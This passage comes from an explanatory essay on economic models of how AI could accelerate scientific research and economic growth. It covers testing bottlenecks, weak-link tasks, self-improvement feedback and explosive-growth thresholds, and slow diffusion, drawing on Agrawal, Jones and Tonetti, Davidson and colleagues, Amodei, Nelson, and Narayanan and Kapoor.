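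But the easiest substitutions may come first. Haber used thermodynamics to narrow down the pressures and temperatures worth trying, though more thermodynamics would not have found the catalyst. If s falls as ideas multiply, extrapolating from a tenfold increase in ideas could badly overstate the effect of a thousandfold increase.

### Choosing what to test

The formula measures ideas by quantity, but much of the benefit of AI may come from choosing better ones. In *Superhuman Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) model innovation as a search through a huge number of combinations, such as possible drug molecules. An AI system ranks the combinations by their chance of success, and scientists then test those whose expected benefit exceeds the cost of testing.

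Suppose 10 out of 1,000 molecules work, a working molecule is worth $50,000, and each test costs $1,000. A molecule is worth testing if its chance of working is at least 2 percent.

| Quality of prediction | Molecules worth testing | Working molecules found | Value minus cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: every molecule has a 1 percent chance | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Fair: a shortlist of 100 contains 8 that work | 100 | 8 | $300,000 |
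| Perfect | 10 | 10 | $490,000 |

As prediction improves, firms first want more tests and then fewer. Agrawal and colleagues find that whether better prediction increases or reduces testing depends on the type of innovation, including whether the firm wants every success or just one. Expensive tests reduce the return on AI. If each candidate on a shortlist had an 8 percent chance of earning $50,000, a test would be worth only $4,000 on average, so the shortlist would be worth nothing if each test cost $5,000.

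The same three economists extended the model in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's *AI in Science* (2026), a separate work from the Google survey of that name. They write the productivity of science as

ω = α · β · γ · δ

where α measures productivity in finding questions, β in finding ideas that might answer them and γ in designing something to test. The last term, δ, is the number of tests a scientist can perform in a given time. In their drug example, γ is the chance that a proposed molecule binds to its target, so the expected number of tests is 1/γ. An AI system that raised γ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would cut the expected number from 1,000 to 100.

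Multiplying the four terms is optimistic because it implies that designs ten times better fully make up for testing ten times slower. But γ is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. If one candidate in eight already succeeds, as in clinical trials, better candidates can raise the number of successes at most eightfold. The model also treats each test as conclusive, a simplification its authors acknowledge.

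Agrawal and colleagues expect scientists' judgement to remain necessary for at least the next decade or so. They would call even a doubling of economic growth, from 2 to 4 percent a year, transformational. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom they quote, expects AI to raise productivity by at most 0.55 percent in total over ten years. He leaves out any large change to science because he thinks it unlikely in that time, so his estimate is weak evidence about what would happen if AI did change science.

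AI may also affect how ambitious firms are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models AI as making it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, so firms at first attempt more radical innovations. But rivals also use AI to replace each innovation sooner. Under some conditions, further automation therefore pushes firms back towards small, safe improvements. This result depends on firms needing a long monopoly to justify a risky project, and may not apply to publicly funded science.

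### Self-improvement and cost disease

Growth models add feedback, because new ideas can make later research more productive. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which first appeared in 2017, includes a very simple version, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. A machine improves itself at a rate that depends on how capable it already is:

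dM/dt = c · M^k

Here M is the machine's capability, c is a constant and k measures the returns to capability. If k is below 1, each improvement is harder to win than the last, and the growth rate falls towards zero. If k is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If k is above 1, capability becomes infinite after a time

T = 1/((k − 1) · g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. With initial growth of 10 percent a year, this takes 20 years if k is 1.5 but 100 years if k is 1.1. Growth can therefore be "explosive" in the mathematical sense and still look ordinary for decades.

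Aghion and his co-authors also considered an economy where machines take over tasks one by one. Explosive growth is possible if machines do everything in both production and research. Otherwise, according to Bazzichi and colleagues' summary, activities that are hard to improve hold growth back. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As technology makes some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on things it has barely improved. In 2025, Benjamin Jones applied the same reasoning to the steps of research.

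### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a quantitative model in which every task is necessary for production and either people or machines can perform each one. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which makes tasks "weak links", meaning that the scarcest ones limit total output.

They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. The answer is the formula for the limit given above, with p as those tasks' share of the economy:

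- Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. Infinite productivity at the tasks software performs would raise total output by about 2 percent if s were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3.
- If cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy, infinite productivity at it would raise output by 50 percent at s = 0.5. At 0.3 the gain would be about 19 percent, which the draft rounds down to 18.
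- Even if machines became infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks, output would rise only 3.6-fold at s = 0.3.

These figures leave out people moving from automated work to the remaining tasks, which would increase the gains.

The best evidence for weak links comes from computers. A chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that it fell because people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. The journal version notes that people's productivity has not risen in proportion to the number of transistors they can use. But earlier computers could not choose hypotheses, so their history may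 be a poor guide to AI systems that can.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. They compare two futures. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060 if machines eventually take over every task.

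If 3 percent of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower scenario, growth looks the same as under full automation for about 75 years, so decades of growth figures might not show whether machines will eventually do every task.

The numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as estimated, the minimum amount by which machines improved faster than people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The estimated income gain after 40 years also changed, from 19 percent in an earlier draft to 13 percent.

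Critics mostly dispute how soon automation will happen. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

The model also leaves out the time spent waiting for slow experiments. Its bottleneck is human labour, so growth can explode once machines do every task, even though drug trials would still take months or years. The model could therefore overestimate both how long it will take to automate the remaining tasks and how fast growth will be afterwards.

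### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors, where progress in one makes the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes in this model if these two kinds of feedback together overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

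Davidson and colleagues calculate that this would happen if AI performed 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. At 8 percent, long-run growth would double. Automating a task in computer hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because hardware research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years.

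The thresholds are so low mainly because tasks combine with s = 1, so slow human tasks never cap output. The six-year simulation also leaves out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and think bottlenecks are important, but they find that growth can still explode with bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

The formula for the limit shows why speed matters. If u is the share of work that machines have not yet taken over, and they are infinitely productive at the rest, output cannot exceed

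(1/u)^(s/(1 − s))

times its original level. At s = 0.3, each halving of u raises this limit by 35 percent. If u halves every year, the limit rises by 35 percent a year. If it halves every ten years, the limit rises by only 3 percent a year. If u stops falling at 5 percent, so does growth from this source.

Jones and Tonetti therefore agree with Davidson and colleagues more than their main results suggest. Both models allow explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks, but they differ on how quickly that might happen. In an experimental science, u would have to include the time that cells take to grow and patients take to recover, which more automation may not reduce.

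Automation may also speed up because workers produce data that machines can learn from. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the data collected each year equal the number of workers divided by the share of tasks people still perform. More data let machines take over more tasks, so workers concentrate on the remaining ones and data on those tasks accumulate faster. If capital grows along with the data, output in the model becomes infinite in finite time, even though tasks can be weak links. This is a kind of learning by doing, but in laboratories it would require people to record skills they rarely write down or film.

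### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task benefits from extra intelligence when other things are scarce. He accepted that experiments take time, that some data do not exist yet and that laws and habits slow things down. But he thought very capable AI would increasingly find ways around these limits. In a passage that Agrawal and colleagues quote, he predicted that such AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

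That is roughly a tenfold speed-up. In the two-input model with equal weights, unlimited ideas could produce it without extra experiments only if s were at least 0.77. Even with unlimited ideas, the number of experiments would have to increase fivefold if s were 0.5, and more than eightfold if s were 0.2.

Amodei gave some reasons to expect a high s. Better scientists choose more informative experiments, and they invent tools that make later experiments easier. He also argued that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect the benefit. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to

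1/d²

where d is the size of the benefit relative to the natural variation between patients. A drug with twice the benefit needs a quarter of the patients, which could cut the time spent on enrolment by three-quarters. Bohn's chip factories had the same advantage with large improvements.

This argument has merit, but it assumes that AI can find drugs with much larger benefits. So far, AI-designed drugs have done about as well as others in Phase II, and even a more effective drug would take time to prove safe. Agrawal and colleagues add that the heads of AI companies have an incentive to be optimistic, because optimism helps them raise money.

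### Nelson on uneven progress

The economist Richard Nelson offered an explanation of why some fields might benefit much more than others. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2003), he asked why people have become much better at some things, such as preventing infectious diseases, but hardly any better at others, such as teaching children.

Nelson thought that much depended on whether people can experiment outside normal practice, get clear results quickly and then rely on those results when they return to it. A vaccine works similarly in many different patients, and researchers can learn a lot about it before they offer it to the public. How well a teaching method works depends on the teacher, the class and the school, so success in one classroom may not carry over to the next. Nelson also thought that strong science and good practice support each other, because standard techniques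 give scientists something stable to study and the resulting theory helps practitioners choose what to try.

In the two-input model, Nelson's conditions affect both E and s. Fast offline tests raise the number of useful experiments, and reliable ones let researchers build theories and simulations that replace further trials. Pisano's comparison of chemistry and biotechnology and Scannell and Bosley's argument about predictive validity both fit this account. By this reasoning, plentiful ideas would at first widen the gap between fields, because they would help most where testing is already good.

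Nelson's evidence comes from comparing the histories of a few very different activities. These activities also differ in funding, incentives and how much people agree about the goal, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between medicine and education comes from experiments.

### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delays even after an invention works. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They argue that people, organisations and institutions have to change before a general technology has large effects, and that these changes take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit the motors.

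They also think that developers need real use to learn what works, which is another case of learning by doing. A self-driving car company has to put cars on the road to discover rare dangers, and because mistakes can kill people, it can expand safely only as its record improves. More intelligence at the company's headquarters would help it learn from each mile, but the cars would still have to drive those miles.

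Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on how quickly organisations can change. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms switch to machines as soon as machines are cheaper, so adding slow adoption to their model would delay growth further. Optimists reply that AI agents could fit into existing jobs as new employees do, without the jobs being redesigned. The rapid spread of AI coding at AI companies supports this view, but software engineers can test their tools immediately and don't need a regulator's permission. Hospitals and drug companies are closer to the cases Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

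### More robots, more experiments

All the limits described so far depend on physical capacity being fixed or growing slowly. Some writers expect AI to remove this constraint by designing robots that build laboratories, factories and more robots. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted that robotics might lag at first, but expected automated engineers to solve the remaining bottlenecks. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes him on this as a motivation.

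In a review revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek find that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, while automating research alone might not. This fits the two-input model. When ideas are abundant and s is below 1, research output grows at the same rate as E, so machines that double the number of laboratories each year would also double research output each year.

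Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* comes to a similar view about AI itself. It gives a chance of about 50 percent that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, 65 percent that better chip technology alone could, and 80 percent that producing more chips alone could. These are the writers' judgements, supported by qualitative arguments. Computing capacity is growing much faster than mouse facilities or trial clinics. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite.

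The argument assumes that machines can reproduce the whole supply chain, including mines, power stations and chip factories. Until then, whatever they cannot make becomes the next weak link. The first robot factories would also take time to build and get working properly, as the wartime shipyards did despite the urgency.

More capacity also helps less when experiments depend on one another. Economists often allow for this by writing progress as proportional to

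R^λ

where R is the amount of research under way at once and λ is 1 if extra projects never duplicate or wait for each other. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1. If it were 0.5, a thousandfold increase in capacity would speed up progress only about 32-fold. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this concern to AI research, where a sudden increase in the number of AI researchers could achieve less than the same amount of work spread over many years.

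Even a moderate λ overstates the benefit of extra capacity when tests must run one after another, as in the furnace trials, because extra capacity then saves no time. Researchers could finish sooner only by finding a faster proxy they can trust or by having ideas good enough to let them skip some of the trials.
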